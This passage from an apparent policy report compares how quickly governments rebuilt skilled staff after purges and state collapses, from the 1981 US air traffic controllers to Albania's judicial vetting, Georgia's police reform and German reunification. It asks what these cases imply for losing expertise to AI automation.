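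GAO found in 1987 that the priority given to controllers had also left the FAA critically short of maintenance technicians, and that some facilities lacked qualified instructors. Congress could not easily follow the FAA's progress. According to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1987), the FAA counted trainees and clerical assistants in its controller workforce. Before the strike it had reported trainees separately from fully certified staff, but it had since stopped. A combined total can recover long before the number of fully certified controllers does.

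The FAA could have rebuilt much faster by rehiring the controllers it had fired. About 500 of them won their jobs back on appeal by January 1985. In a survey for GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986), these controllers said they had needed about four months on average to qualify again, while facility managers said six. A new recruit needed about three years. The managers' average left out 19 people who never requalified, so it somewhat understates the difficulty of requalifying. About 94 per cent of the fired controllers surveyed were interested in returning.

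The government refused to rehire the dismissed controllers. About 60 per cent of the current workforce and 85 per cent of facility managers opposed rehiring anyone, mostly because they feared it would damage morale. Where reinstated controllers had returned, about half of their colleagues said morale had suffered at first, but most said it no longer did. In August 1993 President Bill Clinton allowed the former strikers to apply again, and more than 5,000 applied within about six weeks, but by then the FAA no longer needed many of them. The decade of rebuilding was therefore partly a political choice, since a government in a greater hurry could have used these trained people.

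### Albania's judges and prosecutors

In July 2016 Albania's parliament voted unanimously to change the constitution so that special commissions could examine the assets, professional competence and possible organised crime links of every judge and prosecutor. This process, known as vetting, was a response to a crisis in the judiciary, which only 4 per cent of the public trusted before the reform, according to *Judicial Independence in Albania*, a College of Europe policy brief (Puka, 2026).

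Albania is the closest historical match to the problem of restoration, because the government removed trained people to make the courts work as a check on power again. The last appeal decision came in March 2026. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) gives the final result as 456 dismissals and terminations (57 per cent of cases) and 348 confirmations in office.

Vetting did the most damage to the highest courts. Puka describes how it emptied the Supreme Court and left the Constitutional Court with two active judges. Neither court had a quorum for nearly two years. During that time Albania had no working court that could overturn an unconstitutional law, so a reform meant to restore checks on power had disabled the most important one. Tirana's appeal court worked for a time with 6 of its 31 judges.

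Ordinary cases became much slower. According to Joaquín Urías's *From Backlog to Breakdown* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), an average civil case took 250 days when vetting began and 1,250 days by the end of its first phase. The number of working judges had fallen from over 400 to around 250. Some administrative courts were so far behind that an average case would take more than fourteen years.

Vetting is likely the main cause of these delays, since losing well over a third of the working judges would slow any court system. But Albania already had one of Europe's lowest numbers of judges per person, and for twenty years it had failed to introduce a single case management system. It also closed or merged 20 courts to concentrate the remaining judges, which Urías thinks made the delays worse.

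Slow training prolonged Albania's shortage of judges. Urías estimated in March 2025 that the country needed more than 150 additional judges to return to its previous number. The judges' governing council made 42 appointments that year, according to the European Commission. At that rate, filling the gap would take about three and a half years if nobody left. But the country's school for magistrates admitted only ten new candidates in 2025, far fewer than it could have taught. Its course appears to last three years, since a Tirana judge has suggested letting third-year students hear cases under supervision. The 2025 class will therefore add at most ten judges in about 2028, even if the school admits more candidates in later years.

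As with the controllers, a choice made the delay longer. Parliament knew in 2016 that vetting would remove judges, though not how many, and Albania could have expanded the school well before the courts ran short. Puka mainly criticizes the reformers for assuming that replacements would arrive as fast as judges left.

There are signs of recovery. The European Commission (2025) noted that new appointments had reduced vacancies in courts of first instance. By July 2026, the High Court (Supreme Court) had cleared a massive backlog, according to *Rule of Law* (2026), a summary of the Commission's latest findings in the Albanian newspaper Gazeta Tema. In its own abstract, the Commission says only that the backlog of cases across the system has been "partly reduced". Appeals remain slow. Shehu's report for the German broadcaster DW, *Albania's judicial reform 10 years on* (2026), found that an appeal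 court designed for 78 judges had about 40, with more than 45,800 cases carried over. In the northern city of Shkodra, the head of the local bar told Gazeta Shqip that criminal cases now finish on time but civil ones still lag for lack of judges (*Mungesa e gjyqtarëve ngadalëson proceset civile*, September 2026).

Ordinary courts struggled, but the reform also created a successful new office, SPAK, which has its own prosecutors and court for corruption and organised crime. It has brought charges against a former president and the mayor of Tirana, and the Commission credits it with a solid record of investigations and convictions. The share of companies that rate judicial independence as good rose from 40 per cent in 2025 to 69 per cent in 2026.

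SPAK handles only about 3 per cent of Albania's criminal cases, so its example partly counts against the argument that losing trained officials makes it harder to restore checks on power. If a restoring government mainly needs to bring powerful people to trial, it may need a few dozen excellent investigators and prosecutors rather than a whole profession. Albania found them during a severe shortage, but it did so by giving SPAK protection and resources that other courts lacked. SPAK's prosecutors were also already trained, and a country where nobody had practised complex investigations for ten years would have had fewer good candidates.

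Albania could not rehire the people it had dismissed, as the FAA could have, because bringing back the judges would have defeated the purpose of removing them. A few may return anyway. *Nine Dismissed Magistrates Seek Return to Albania’s Justice System* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 at least nine former magistrates were asking the Constitutional Court to review their removal, and that the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that the vetting of four of them violated their rights. The problem is hardest for a restoring government when the experienced people available are the ones it does not trust.

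### Turkey after the coup attempt

Turkey refilled its courts much faster. After part of the army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government purged the judiciary of people it accused of supporting Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for the attempt. By November 2019 it had dismissed 3,926 judges and prosecutors, according to Reuters' *Special Report* (2020). The total has since passed 4,500, according to Rechters voor Rechters' *Joint Statement on 10 years of Destruction of Judicial Independence*, which four European judges' organisations issued in July 2026.

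Over the same period Turkey recruited at least 9,323 new judges and prosecutors, more than two for each one dismissed. Reuters counted about 21,000 in office in 2020. If one ignores ordinary retirements, these figures imply there were about 15,600 before the purge. On that estimate, the government removed roughly a quarter of them and built a judiciary a third larger than the old one in less than four years.

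Experience did not keep up, and in 2020 at least 45 per cent of judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. Hakkı Köylü, who chaired parliament's justice commission for Erdoğan's own party, admitted that some had started without adequate training and hoped that higher courts would correct their rulings. But the highest appeals court was also short of experienced people, and its president warned that appointing judges with under five years' experience to it put fair trials at risk.

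A commercial lawyer in Istanbul told Reuters that a young judge had easily decided a simple dispute over a small debt but did not know how to write the verdict, so the two of them wrote it together at the judge's request. In the trial of two Kurdish politicians, 16 judges passed through a panel of three, and the defendants' lawyer had to explain the indictment again to each new set. Turkish officials describe such changes of judges as routine, while lawyers told Reuters that the government uses them to control the courts. The new judges also faced a caseload that even experienced judges would have struggled with, since the authorities investigated more than half a million people after the coup attempt.

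Rebuilding was fast partly because standards fell. According to the judges' organisations, the government abolished the minimum mark in the written entrance exam, which let it choose loyal candidates over able ones. These organisations are campaigning for their dismissed colleagues, so they are not neutral, but senior figures in the Turkish system made similar complaints about training.

Ten years later, the organisations say, Turkey's courts are still not independent. The government has not been trying to restore their independence, so the case doesn't show that rebuilding it takes more than ten years. It does show that a later government may learn little from the fact that the courts are fully staffed. Many of the judges recruited in 2017 now have nine years' experience, so a new government would find plenty who know how to run a trial, but it might not find any who have practised ruling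 against the state.

### Iraq and China

In Iraq the dismissals were part of a general collapse, which makes their effect hard to isolate. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority banned the four highest ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed every full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 20,000 to more than 100,000. Most public employees kept their jobs, but the order targeted senior managers, many of whom had joined the party because promotion required it.

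Looters had already stripped many ministries, and a week after the first order the authority dissolved the army. An insurgency followed. Nobody can say how well the ministries would have recovered if they had lost only their managers. The authority soon decided it had gone too far, and in 2004 it moved to let thousands of dismissed teachers return. Iraq's parliament relaxed the rules further in 2008. Like the American controllers, the dismissed Iraqis were a reserve that the government could have used from the start, but it was reluctant to do so for political reasons.

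China has the longest record of rebuilding a legal system. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 destroyed the country's small legal profession, and the government closed the justice ministry in 1959. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the prosecution service stopped working and law schools shut. As a result, a generation of lawyers was never trained, which makes China's case more like the automation scenario than the other purges discussed here.

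China restored the prosecution service in 1978 and the justice ministry in 1979, and allowed lawyers to practise again under 1980 regulations. It filled the courts quickly, often with former soldiers and officials who had no legal education. Raising judges' qualifications took far longer. China passed its first law setting general requirements for judges in 1995, when fewer than one judge in ten had a university degree, by official figures. About half had one by 2005, more than 25 years after rebuilding began.

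A degree is only a rough measure of whether someone can judge a case. China also had few trained judges even before 1957, so much of this time went into building a new profession. And the Communist Party never wanted courts that could overrule it. The Chinese record therefore offers considerable evidence of how long it takes to train a profession when few teachers are left, but almost no evidence of how long it takes to restore a check on power.

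### Researchers who left or lost their posts

A government can lose experts without firing them, for example by relocating their jobs. In 2019 the US Agriculture Department moved most positions at two research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to the Kansas City area. Most of the staff told to move declined. GAO found in a 2022 review that both agencies shrank and became less productive, but largely recovered in size and productivity after about two years. By then, most employees were new and had less experience at the agencies than the people they had replaced.

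This was an administrative reorganisation rather than a purge, and the agencies carried on throughout, so it resembles automation in ways that the Turkish case does not. It is also fairly good news for a restoring government, since two years is well within a single term. However, the department was hiring economists and grant managers, whom universities train in large numbers, whereas no university course teaches how a particular ministry hides its spending.

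Economist Fabian Waldinger found a much more lasting loss in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). From 1933 the Nazis dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, roughly 15 per cent of researchers at German universities. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Because some science departments lost many people but few buildings, and others the reverse, Waldinger could compare the two kinds of damage.

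Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists to dismissals reduced its research output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings to bombing reduced it by about 0.05. The effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, almost half a century later, long after the effect of the bombing had disappeared. This seems to be partly because departments that had lost excellent scientists went on to hire weaker ones. If audit offices work in a similar way, a lack of good investigators today would make it harder to choose and train good ones later.

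This evidence applies only partly to government offices. A few outstanding people produce a large share of important research, whereas a court registry depends more on having many competent staff. Scientists also compete for a place at the frontier of their field, so a department that teaches and publishes well can still count as damaged in these figures. A government restoring checks on power needs prosecutors who can win cases, but they don't have to be the best in the world.

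### How well purges predict losses from automation

Unlike gradual automation, a purge or mass dismissal is sudden, and everyone knows it has happened. The FAA reduced flights within days because it could see which towers were empty. When AI takes over work gradually, a government has years to adjust, but no sudden shortage forces it to act.

Purges also tend to spare some of the people who can teach. The FAA still had several thousand certified controllers and an academy that had screened trainees for more than five years, but it still ran short of instructors. It could also have called on thousands of former controllers who had been out of the job for only a few years. An office that has relied on AI for fifteen years may have neither teachers nor former staff available. In this respect, rebuilding would probably be harder than it was after the purges.

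In other respects, these cases make rebuilding after automation look harder than it might be. Political decisions lengthened the delay in most of them, including refusing to rehire strikers, admitting very few students to Albania's school for magistrates, and favouring loyalty in Turkey. A government trying to restore checks on power could avoid some of these mistakes if it put skill first. Automated systems would also keep running while it trained staff, so pensions would still arrive and courts could still register claims, provided that the government could trust the systems it had inherited. Albania's courts had no such help as their cases piled up.

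Rebuilding also takes longer when more people have to be replaced. Replacing 8,200 controllers created a queue for training that lasted for years. An anti-corruption office that needs 50 investigators has almost no queue, so its rebuilding time depends mainly on how long it takes to train one person. Controllers and Albanian judges took about three years to train after they were selected. A government could train investigators in that time within a four-year term if it started at once and had people to teach them, but they would be handling their first large cases as the next election approached.

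When the whole state had collapsed, governments lost even more, but they sometimes rebuilt particular services faster than any of these. The table compares the seven cases. Its figures for experience are rougher than those for staff numbers, because only the FAA certified each employee's ability to work unaided.

| Case | Number removed | Share of staff | Training time | Time to recover numbers | Time to recover experience | What failed meanwhile |
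|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | About 11,400 | Two thirds | About 3 years | 9 to 11 years by official counts | Certified staff still 18 per cent short after 9 years | Fewer flights until December 1983, then heavy overtime and a disputed loss of safety |
| Albanian judges and prosecutors, 2016–2026 | 456 | 57 per cent of those vetted | Apparently 3 years | Not recovered by 2025 | No measure available | Top courts without a quorum for nearly 2 years; civil cases five times slower |
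| Turkish judges and prosecutors, from 2016 | 3,926 by late 2019, later over 4,500 | Roughly a quarter by late 2019 | Inadequate for some recruits | Under 4 years | At least 45 per cent had 3 years or less in 2020 | Quality of trials; independence not restored by 2026 |
| Iraqi officials, 2003 | About 20,000 to over 100,000 | A minority overall, but many senior managers | Varied by post | No reliable date | No reliable date | Management of ministries, amid looting and war |
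| Chinese legal system, 1957–1976 | No reliable total | Almost all practising lawyers | Several years for a law degree | A few years for the courts | Over 25 years until about half of judges had degrees | Prosecution service, legal defence and law schools |
| Two US Agriculture Department agencies, 2019 | Most staff told to move | More than half of those told to move | Varied by post | About 2 years | Not recovered after 2 years | Research and grant work, temporarily |
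| German academics, from 1933 | Over 1,000 | Roughly 15 per cent | Many years | Not the measure used | Research output still lower in 1980 | Scientific research in the departments affected |

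## How long has rebuilding taken after a state collapsed, and why was it sometimes quick?

A purge leaves most of the state in place. The American aviation authority still had a payroll and an academy after it fired its controllers, and Albania still had a tax office to raise money for new judges. After a collapse, a government may have to rebuild the courts and the tax office at the same time. This takes decades, according to statistical estimates. Yet Georgia put a new traffic police on its roads within months, and eastern Germany reorganised its courts in about three years. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether a government could find people who already knew the work, and on how long the work takes to learn.

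### Estimates that run to decades

The basic method comes from Pritchett and de Weijer (2010), in *Fragile States*, a background paper for the World Bank. A fragile state, in their definition, lacks the will or the capability to carry out the core functions of a developed one. They estimate how long it would need to reach a modest standard in the same way as one estimates a journey, by dividing distance by speed:

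years needed = (threshold score − current score) ÷ improvement per year

Pritchett and de Weijer's main example uses the International Country Risk Guide's ratings of bureaucratic quality, which run from 0 to 4. Fragile states averaged 1.0, which was 1.5 points below the threshold of 2.5, about the level of Kenya or Malawi at the time. Between 1985 and 2009 the fragile states' scores fell on average, and at that pace they would never reach the threshold. Other countries improved by about 0.013 points a year, a pace at which closing the gap would take 116 years. The twenty fastest improvers gained about 0.075 points a year, which would close it in 20 years. Guyana, the fastest, rose from 0 to 3 over the period, or 0.125 points a year, which would close it in 12. Pritchett and de Weijer consider even the 20-year scenario massively optimistic.

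They repeated the calculation for other measures. On each of those below, fragile states would never reach the threshold at their own recent pace.

| Measure | Starting score | Threshold | Years at the average pace of other countries | Years at the pace of the fastest twenty | Years at the pace of the fastest country to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality (0 to 4) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 116 | 20 | 12 |
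| Corruption (0 to 6, higher is better) | 1.8 | 3.5 | Never | 27 | 14 |
| Government effectiveness (−2.5 to 2.5) | −1.18 | 0.5 | 2,646 | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law (−2.5 to 2.5) | −1.22 | 0.5 | Never | 41 | 17 |

Rule of law comes closest to describing working checks on power, and it takes the longest to achieve at the pace of the fastest twenty, partly because its threshold is harder to reach. The last two measures are World Bank indicators with a world average of zero, so a fragile state has to overtake the average country to reach the threshold of 0.5.

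Democracy scores, by contrast, can change within a year. The Polity index rates countries from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, and a country's score depends partly on whether it holds elections. Mozambique went from −6 in 1993 to +6 in 1994. Bangladesh rose from −5 to +6 between 1990 and 1991, then fell from +6 to −6 between 2006 and 2007. Voters can therefore elect a government that wants to restore checks many years before the state has the staff to run them. Bangladesh's fall also suggests that elections can stop again before the state has rebuilt that staff.

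This gap creates a temptation to ask too much of a weak institution too soon, which Pritchett and de Weijer call premature load bearing. They think it can destroy what little the institution has built, just as an injured athlete who puts weight on a leg too soon can make the injury worse. A government restoring checks on power would run this risk if it gave newly trained prosecutors a former president as their first defendant. If the trial collapsed, the new office might lose its reputation.

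### How much the estimates can tell a restoring government

As Pritchett and de Weijer admit, the scores rest largely on the judgement of experts, who may rate a state highly because its institutions look right. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where a foreign mission to restore justice spent millions of dollars on a modern jail and courthouse. Anyone who rated the justice system by its buildings would have recorded excellent progress, but the country used the courthouse only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

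Researchers can test what government offices do instead of asking experts. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers posted ten letters with false addresses to each of 159 countries. Almost all countries have signed a convention that requires them to return such letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days, while 16 countries never returned any. Filing identical small claims in many countries' courts every few years would produce far more useful results here than another index of perceptions.

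A second, more important weakness is that most of the countries in these calculations were building a capable state for the first time, whereas a restoring government wants to recover one it had. Laws, buildings and some experienced people usually survive, so recovery ought to be quicker. There are hints of this in the figures. Iraq's score for regulatory quality rose from −2.94 in 1996 to −1.09 in 2008, more than twice the average pace of the fastest twenty countries. But Pritchett and de Weijer describe that as a recovery from a disastrous level to a very bad one. Andrews and colleagues also found strong rebounds in Liberia, Niger and Guinea-Bissau, but progress in two of the three had reversed since 2006.

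Recovery time also depends on where a country starts. If a reasonably well-run country fell from 3 to 2 on bureaucratic quality under a bad government, recovering would take about 8 years at Guyana's pace and about 13 at the pace of the fastest twenty countries. These figures reflect how fast countries improved under the governments they had, many of which didn't want strong courts, so they can't show how fast a country could improve under a government that tried hard.

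Later findings are not much more encouraging. Andrews and colleagues averaged three indices into a scale of state strength, with Somalia near 0 and Singapore near 10. Of 102 historically developing countries, only eight had strong states, and 36 of the 49 weak ones had been getting weaker since 1996. A country improving faster than nine in ten of the others gained 0.032 points a year. At that pace, a country at the top of the weak group would need another 78 years to reach the "strong" level, only just above Uruguay's score.

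Decline can be much faster than this. On one of the three indices, Argentina fell from 6.8 to 4.8 between 2000 and 2012, or about 0.17 points a year. Regaining those two points at 0.032 a year would take more than sixty years. The comparison is partly unfair, because experts who marked Argentina down after its economic crash could mark it up again just as quickly. Still, Pritchett (2025), in *Exits from the Four-Lane Highway to National Development*, also sees faster decline than improvement in data up to 2022. Myanmar's score rose a long way between 2004 and 2018, then fell steeply within four years, during which the army seized power. Indonesia, one of Asia's best performers, took 26 years to gain nearly 12 points out of 100. Pritchett thinks that revolutions and similar upheavals often destroy working institutions much faster than they make new ones possible. The World Bank indicators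 behind this update are reset each year to keep the world average at zero, so they show only whether a country gained on others. Pritchett replies that an index that is not reset in this way shows, if anything, a slight decline.

These numbers are a good reason to distrust any plan to build a capable state from almost nothing in one term of office, but they are a poor guide to how long it takes to restaff an audit office. Individual cases are more informative about particular offices than national scores are, because capability varies enormously inside a country, as Andrews and colleagues themselves point out. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars while its schools and tax collection struggled. A restoring government needs only some of its offices to work well. The more recent *Can Outsiders Help Build State Capability?* (Andrews and Samji, 2026) argues that many states have substantial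 capacity but fail to turn it into performance, because performance depends on whether officials have the power to act. Poland's auditors were in that position in 2021, when they had found the misuse of the Justice Fund but nobody would prosecute.

### Cambodia after 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 until January 1979. It abolished the courts, emptied the cities and caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people, at least a fifth of the population. It treated educated people as enemies. When Vietnamese troops drove it from power, between six and twelve trained jurists were still alive in the country, by the usual estimates. These estimates are rough, partly because survivors had learned to hide their education.

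No other modern legal system has come so close to losing everyone who worked in it. The new government appointed judges anyway, many of them former teachers, and gave them short courses. It opened a school for judges and prosecutors only in the early 2000s, more than twenty years later, when most of the country's judges still had no law degree.

The shortage of teachers does not seem to explain so long a delay by itself. If ten surviving jurists had each trained ten people over three years, and everyone had then done the same over the next three, Cambodia would have had more than 1,200 trained jurists after six years. In practice, the survivors had ministries to run, there were hardly any books, civil war continued, and most Western countries refused to deal with a government that Vietnam had installed. Just as important, that government wanted courts that followed the party's instructions,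 so it had little use for independent lawyers.

Elections again came first in Cambodia, where the United Nations organised a national vote in 1993. The constitution of that year promised an independent judiciary. In 2017 the supreme court dissolved the main opposition party, whose leader was already in jail. By then the country had far more trained lawyers than in 1979, so politics had become the main reason its courts were a weak check on power.

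Cambodia brought in foreign judges and prosecutors to work alongside its own in a special court for the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders. The court opened in 2006 and delivered its first verdict in 2010, 31 years after the regime fell, though much of the delay came from years of bargaining between the government and the United Nations.

Cambodia also shows a flaw in the long-range estimates, which can easily make a catastrophe followed by recovery look like decades of slow growth. Pritchett and colleagues calculated that Cambodia would need 159 years to reach Singapore's level. They assumed that each country started from zero at independence, which for Cambodia was 1953, and divided its progress up to 2008 by the years in between. But if Cambodia was back at zero in 1979, it made the same progress in 29 years instead of 55, and the estimate falls to about 84 years, which is still a very long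 time.

### Georgia's traffic police

Georgia had many police officers before 2004, but they did very little policing. Traffic officers stopped cars to collect bribes, passed a share to their superiors, and sometimes paid for extra road signs to give themselves more chances to stop people. After the Rose Revolution of 2003, Mikheil Saakashvili won the presidency with 97 per cent of the vote and dismissed most of the traffic officers.

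The number of people who lost their jobs is less certain than many accounts suggest. *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, a World Bank book from 2012, describes the firing of 16,000 traffic police in a single day. Kakachia and O'Shea, in *Why does police reform appear to have been more successful in Georgia*, give about the same number for the police as a whole, and warn that the interior ministry had not kept accurate records. The Economist (September 2004) reported 12,000 dismissals, with 3,500 to follow. Both of these counts cover the whole police force, so the World Bank's figure probably includes many officers who did not work in traffic.

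The dismissals left Georgia with virtually no traffic police for a month, according to *Police Reform in Georgia*, an Oxford case study (Osmanov, 2020). The ministry kept only 15 per cent of the old traffic officers and hired and trained most of the new patrol police from scratch. It tested the new force in the capital, Tbilisi, and gradually extended it to the main highways and other cities, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Public Impact Fundamentals*.

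Georgia's replacement of its traffic police shows that rebuilding can be quick for this kind of work. But the month without traffic police did little harm because the old force had done almost nothing for road safety. *Fighting Corruption in Public Services* reports that many observers thought the roads became safer. A country that lost a competent service would notice its absence much more.

The recruits were mostly young people, chosen because they had no police background. They could quickly learn what they needed to know. Their training built on a manual written for the new police in Kosovo. According to Eurasia Review's *Reform Of Law Enforcement Agencies*, the donors who advised on the reform included the European Commission, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the American aid agency. Close supervision made up for some of the recruits' inexperience.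 The ministry paired some officers with undercover colleagues, and sent drivers out at night with a broken headlight and 20 lari to offer as a bribe. Motorists now paid their fines at banks, so officers no longer handled the money.

A nine- or tenfold rise in police pay also mattered. Tax collection soon grew enough to support it, but at first the government also turned to foreign donors and took money from business owners, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Police Reform in Georgia*.

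Shota Utiashvili, then a senior Georgian official, later said that the reformers had started with the traffic police because it was easiest, and that a unit fighting organised crime would have been a problem. The criminal police, whose work takes more expertise, kept a third of their old officers. El Salvador, Bogotá and Camden, New Jersey, also disbanded whole forces (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), but each rehired some of the old officers.

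By 2010 hardly any Georgians suspected the road police of taking irregular payments, compared with 13 per cent of Russians and more than 40 per cent of people in Kyrgyzstan, according to a survey that Kakachia and O'Shea cite. But the new police did not restrain the government that created them. In 2007 they violently broke up opposition protests. Kakachia and O'Shea describe a justice system in which acquittals had become almost impossible, and *Reforming the Police in Post-Soviet States* concludes that the reform made Saakashvili's government more reliant on the police. The party that replaced Saakashvili's in 2012 promised to take politics out of the force, but soon used it to pursue members of the previous government. Public trust in the police fell from 67 per cent in 2011 to 47 per cent in 2019. Georgia rebuilt a large part of its administrative capacity in a year or two, but fifteen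 years later it still lacked police independent of the government.

### Eastern Germany's borrowed judges

When communist East Germany joined the Federal Republic on 3 October 1990, most West German law took effect there almost at once. The east had about 1,500 judges and somewhat fewer prosecutors. They had studied a different legal system, and some had sent people to prison for trying to leave the country. Committees examined each of those who wanted to stay. Fewer than half remained in the justice system, and in Berlin only a small minority did.

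The courts also needed more people than before. Western law brought administrative and tax cases that East German courts had rarely heard, and former owners filed more than two million claims for property that the communist state had taken. The eastern states had to handle this larger caseload, under unfamiliar law, with fewer than half of their old judges. By the reasoning of the long-range estimates, rebuilding the courts should have taken a generation.

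Putting the basic structure in place took about three years. By the end of 1993 all the eastern states had replaced their old courts with the western system of local and regional courts. Land registries remained badly behind for longer, which delayed building and investment. But the justice system could already prosecute powerful people. In January 1992 courts convicted the first border guards for shooting people at the Berlin Wall, and in August 1997 a Berlin court sentenced Egon Krenz, the last communist leader, to six and a half years in prison.

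The trained people came from the west. Western states partnered with eastern ones and lent them judges, prosecutors and registry staff. Retired judges also went back to work, and young western graduates took permanent posts. Officials who moved received a pay supplement nicknamed "bush money". Across all branches of government, around 35,000 western officials worked in the east in the first half of the 1990s. West Germany had over 17,000 judges, so it could lend several hundred without closing any courts at home.

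Borrowed staff also helped the officials who had stayed learn the new law, since they worked on real cases together. *Development as Capability Building Foundation for Problem Driven Change* (2026) argues that officials develop their abilities better this way than through training or outside technical help alone. Its evidence is fairly weak, since it consists of participants' own accounts of such programmes, but the idea fits the way clerks and auditors pass on tacit knowledge.

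No other collapsed state has had the kind of help East Germany had. The officials sent from the west spoke the same language and knew the law the east had just adopted, and one of the world's richest countries paid for them. Even so, some East Germans resented the western judges and saw the trials of former officials as victors' justice. A government trying to restore checks on power could expect the same complaint if it brought in foreigners.

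### West Germany's returning officials

After 1945 the Allies had faced a similar problem in the whole of Germany, with no friendly neighbour to borrow officials from. They closed the courts and dismissed officials who had belonged to the Nazi party, who included the great majority of judges and prosecutors. The British soon allowed courts to appoint one former party member for each judge with a clean record, a rule that Germans called the piggyback procedure. In 1946 they dropped even this limit.

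The new Federal Republic went further with a 1951 law that gave several hundred thousand former officials a claim to return to public service. Many were refugees from lost eastern territories, and others had lost their posts in the Allied purge. Public employers had to set aside a fifth of their posts for these officials. The law excluded people whom the purge tribunals had put in the two most serious categories, along with most of the secret police.

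Rehiring the old regime's officials restored West Germany's administrative capacity. Within about six years of total defeat, the country again had courts, tax offices and ministries full of people who knew their jobs. But it caused problems when those institutions had to deal with the old regime's crimes. Historians working for the justice ministry found in 2016 that 90 of the 170 lawyers who had held senior posts there between 1949 and 1973 had been Nazi party members. No West German court ever passed a final conviction on a judge of the People's Court, which had sentenced thousands of the regime's opponents to death. In 1968 an obscure change to the law on minor offences unexpectedly made it too late to prosecute many people who had assisted in Nazi murders. Eduard Dreher, a former Nazi prosecutor, was in charge of criminal law reform at the ministry. Historians have not been able to prove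 that he intended this result, but only a very skilled lawyer could have slipped such a change through.

So a reserve of former officials can restore a state's ability to function and still protect people the state ought to investigate. West Germany avoided this problem partly by appointing different people to a few decisive posts. The first judges of its constitutional court, which opened in 1951 and became a powerful check, included several whom the Nazis had persecuted or driven into exile. Fritz Bauer, the prosecutor who brought Auschwitz guards to trial in 1963, had also spent years in exile. As with Albania's special prosecutors, a few trusted and capable people made a great difference.

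The Soviet zone, by contrast, removed most of its judges and prosecutors in the same years and replaced them with "people's judges", whose training at first lasted about six months. By the early 1950s they held most of the judgeships. The zone filled its courts about as quickly as the west did, without using former Nazis. But the communist party helped to choose the trainees, and the courts they staffed convicted the party's opponents. We cannot tell how much the short training contributed to this, because the party would have wanted obedient courts however long the judges had studied.

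### Does a reserve of trained people explain the speed?

The obvious explanation for these differences is that a state recovers quickly when it can call on trained people who could soon do the work, whether former officials, staff from other agencies, or foreigners. West Germany rehired its former officials, and eastern Germany borrowed officials from outside. Cambodia had almost no trained people at home, and the jurists who had fled abroad had little reason to return to a country at war.

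Georgia does not fit this explanation, since it deliberately avoided experienced people and was the fastest of all. The explanation must also account for how long the job takes to learn. A government badly needs a reserve of trained people if it must wait three years for a new air traffic controller, but not if it can train a patrol officer in weeks. Georgia's reformers kept more of the old staff where the work was harder, which supports this. The American case also fits, since the government refused to use a large reserve of air traffic controllers and recovery took around a decade. Turkey lowered its standards to refill its courts with beginners in under four years, so its speed does not contradict the revised explanation.

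Money is a serious rival explanation. West Germany had rapid growth and American aid in the 1950s and paid for the east's recovery in the 1990s, and Georgia multiplied police pay. Cambodia was one of the poorest countries in the world. Political will is another, since the slow cases include several governments that did not want independent courts. Nobody can separate these influences properly with so few cases, each chosen because it is well known. But judges take time to train, even with money and political will. Eastern Germany had plenty of both, yet without its western colleagues it would probably have waited several more years for its courts. A better test would compare many offices that lost staff at about the same time, and record whether each could rehire former employees. Eastern Germany's courts and registries might make such a test possible if their personnel files survive, since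 some received far more western staff than others.

### If many countries automate at once

Each country that borrowed trained people got them from a place that had not suffered the same loss. Automation could leave fewer such places, because governments are buying similar AI systems in the same decade.

Suppose ten countries each have 1,000 fraud investigators, and one of them loses 900. If each of the other nine lends a tenth of its staff, together they can replace all 900. Now suppose that all ten have let AI do most of the work and kept only 100 investigators each. If the other nine again lent a tenth of their staff, they would supply only 90 people. They would also be more reluctant to lend, since each would be short of staff at home.

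The domestic reserve of skilled people would also shrink. Former officials are most useful in the first years after they leave. If their ages were spread evenly between 25 and 65 when the posts disappeared, a quarter would have passed 65 within ten years and half within twenty, and many of the rest would have settled in other careers. Private firms often employ people with similar skills, but they are adopting AI too and could lose those skills. Staff at the Nordic accounting firm forgot how to depreciate clients' buildings, and the firm had to call in consultants from its software vendor. If such specialists became rare, a restoring government would have to compete for them with banks and law firms.

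The loss may be less uniform than this. Governments adopt AI at very different speeds, and France has said that it will not use AI to replace civil servants. Some countries may keep experts because their records are too disorganised to automate. A few people who can teach can also train many others, as the arithmetic for Cambodia showed, so a handful of borrowed instructors might be enough if a government had six years to wait, but it may have only four.

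Most countries could never have borrowed many judges from abroad. A Portuguese judge cannot hear cases in Estonia without learning the language and the law, and eastern Germany avoided this problem only because it had joined West Germany. Auditors and forensic accountants can move more easily, since a false invoice looks much the same in Portugal and Estonia. If many states let these two professions shrink at the same time, a government trying to restore checks on power would lose the foreign help it could most realistically hope for.

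## Is the loss irreversible or only slow to repair?

If other countries had no auditors to lend, a government restoring checks on power would take longer to rebuild, but the loss of trained officials would not be permanent. People have learned to investigate fraud before and can in principle learn it again, though the government needs them to do so before it loses office.

A loss is strictly irreversible if nothing anyone does can repair it. For example, an unrecorded language cannot be recovered once its last speaker dies. A loss is practically irreversible if it could be repaired in principle, but not in the time a restoring government is likely to have. Climate scientists make a similar distinction. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) calls the loss of ice sheets "technically reversible", but warns that many such changes cannot be reversed on timescales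 that matter to today's decision makers.

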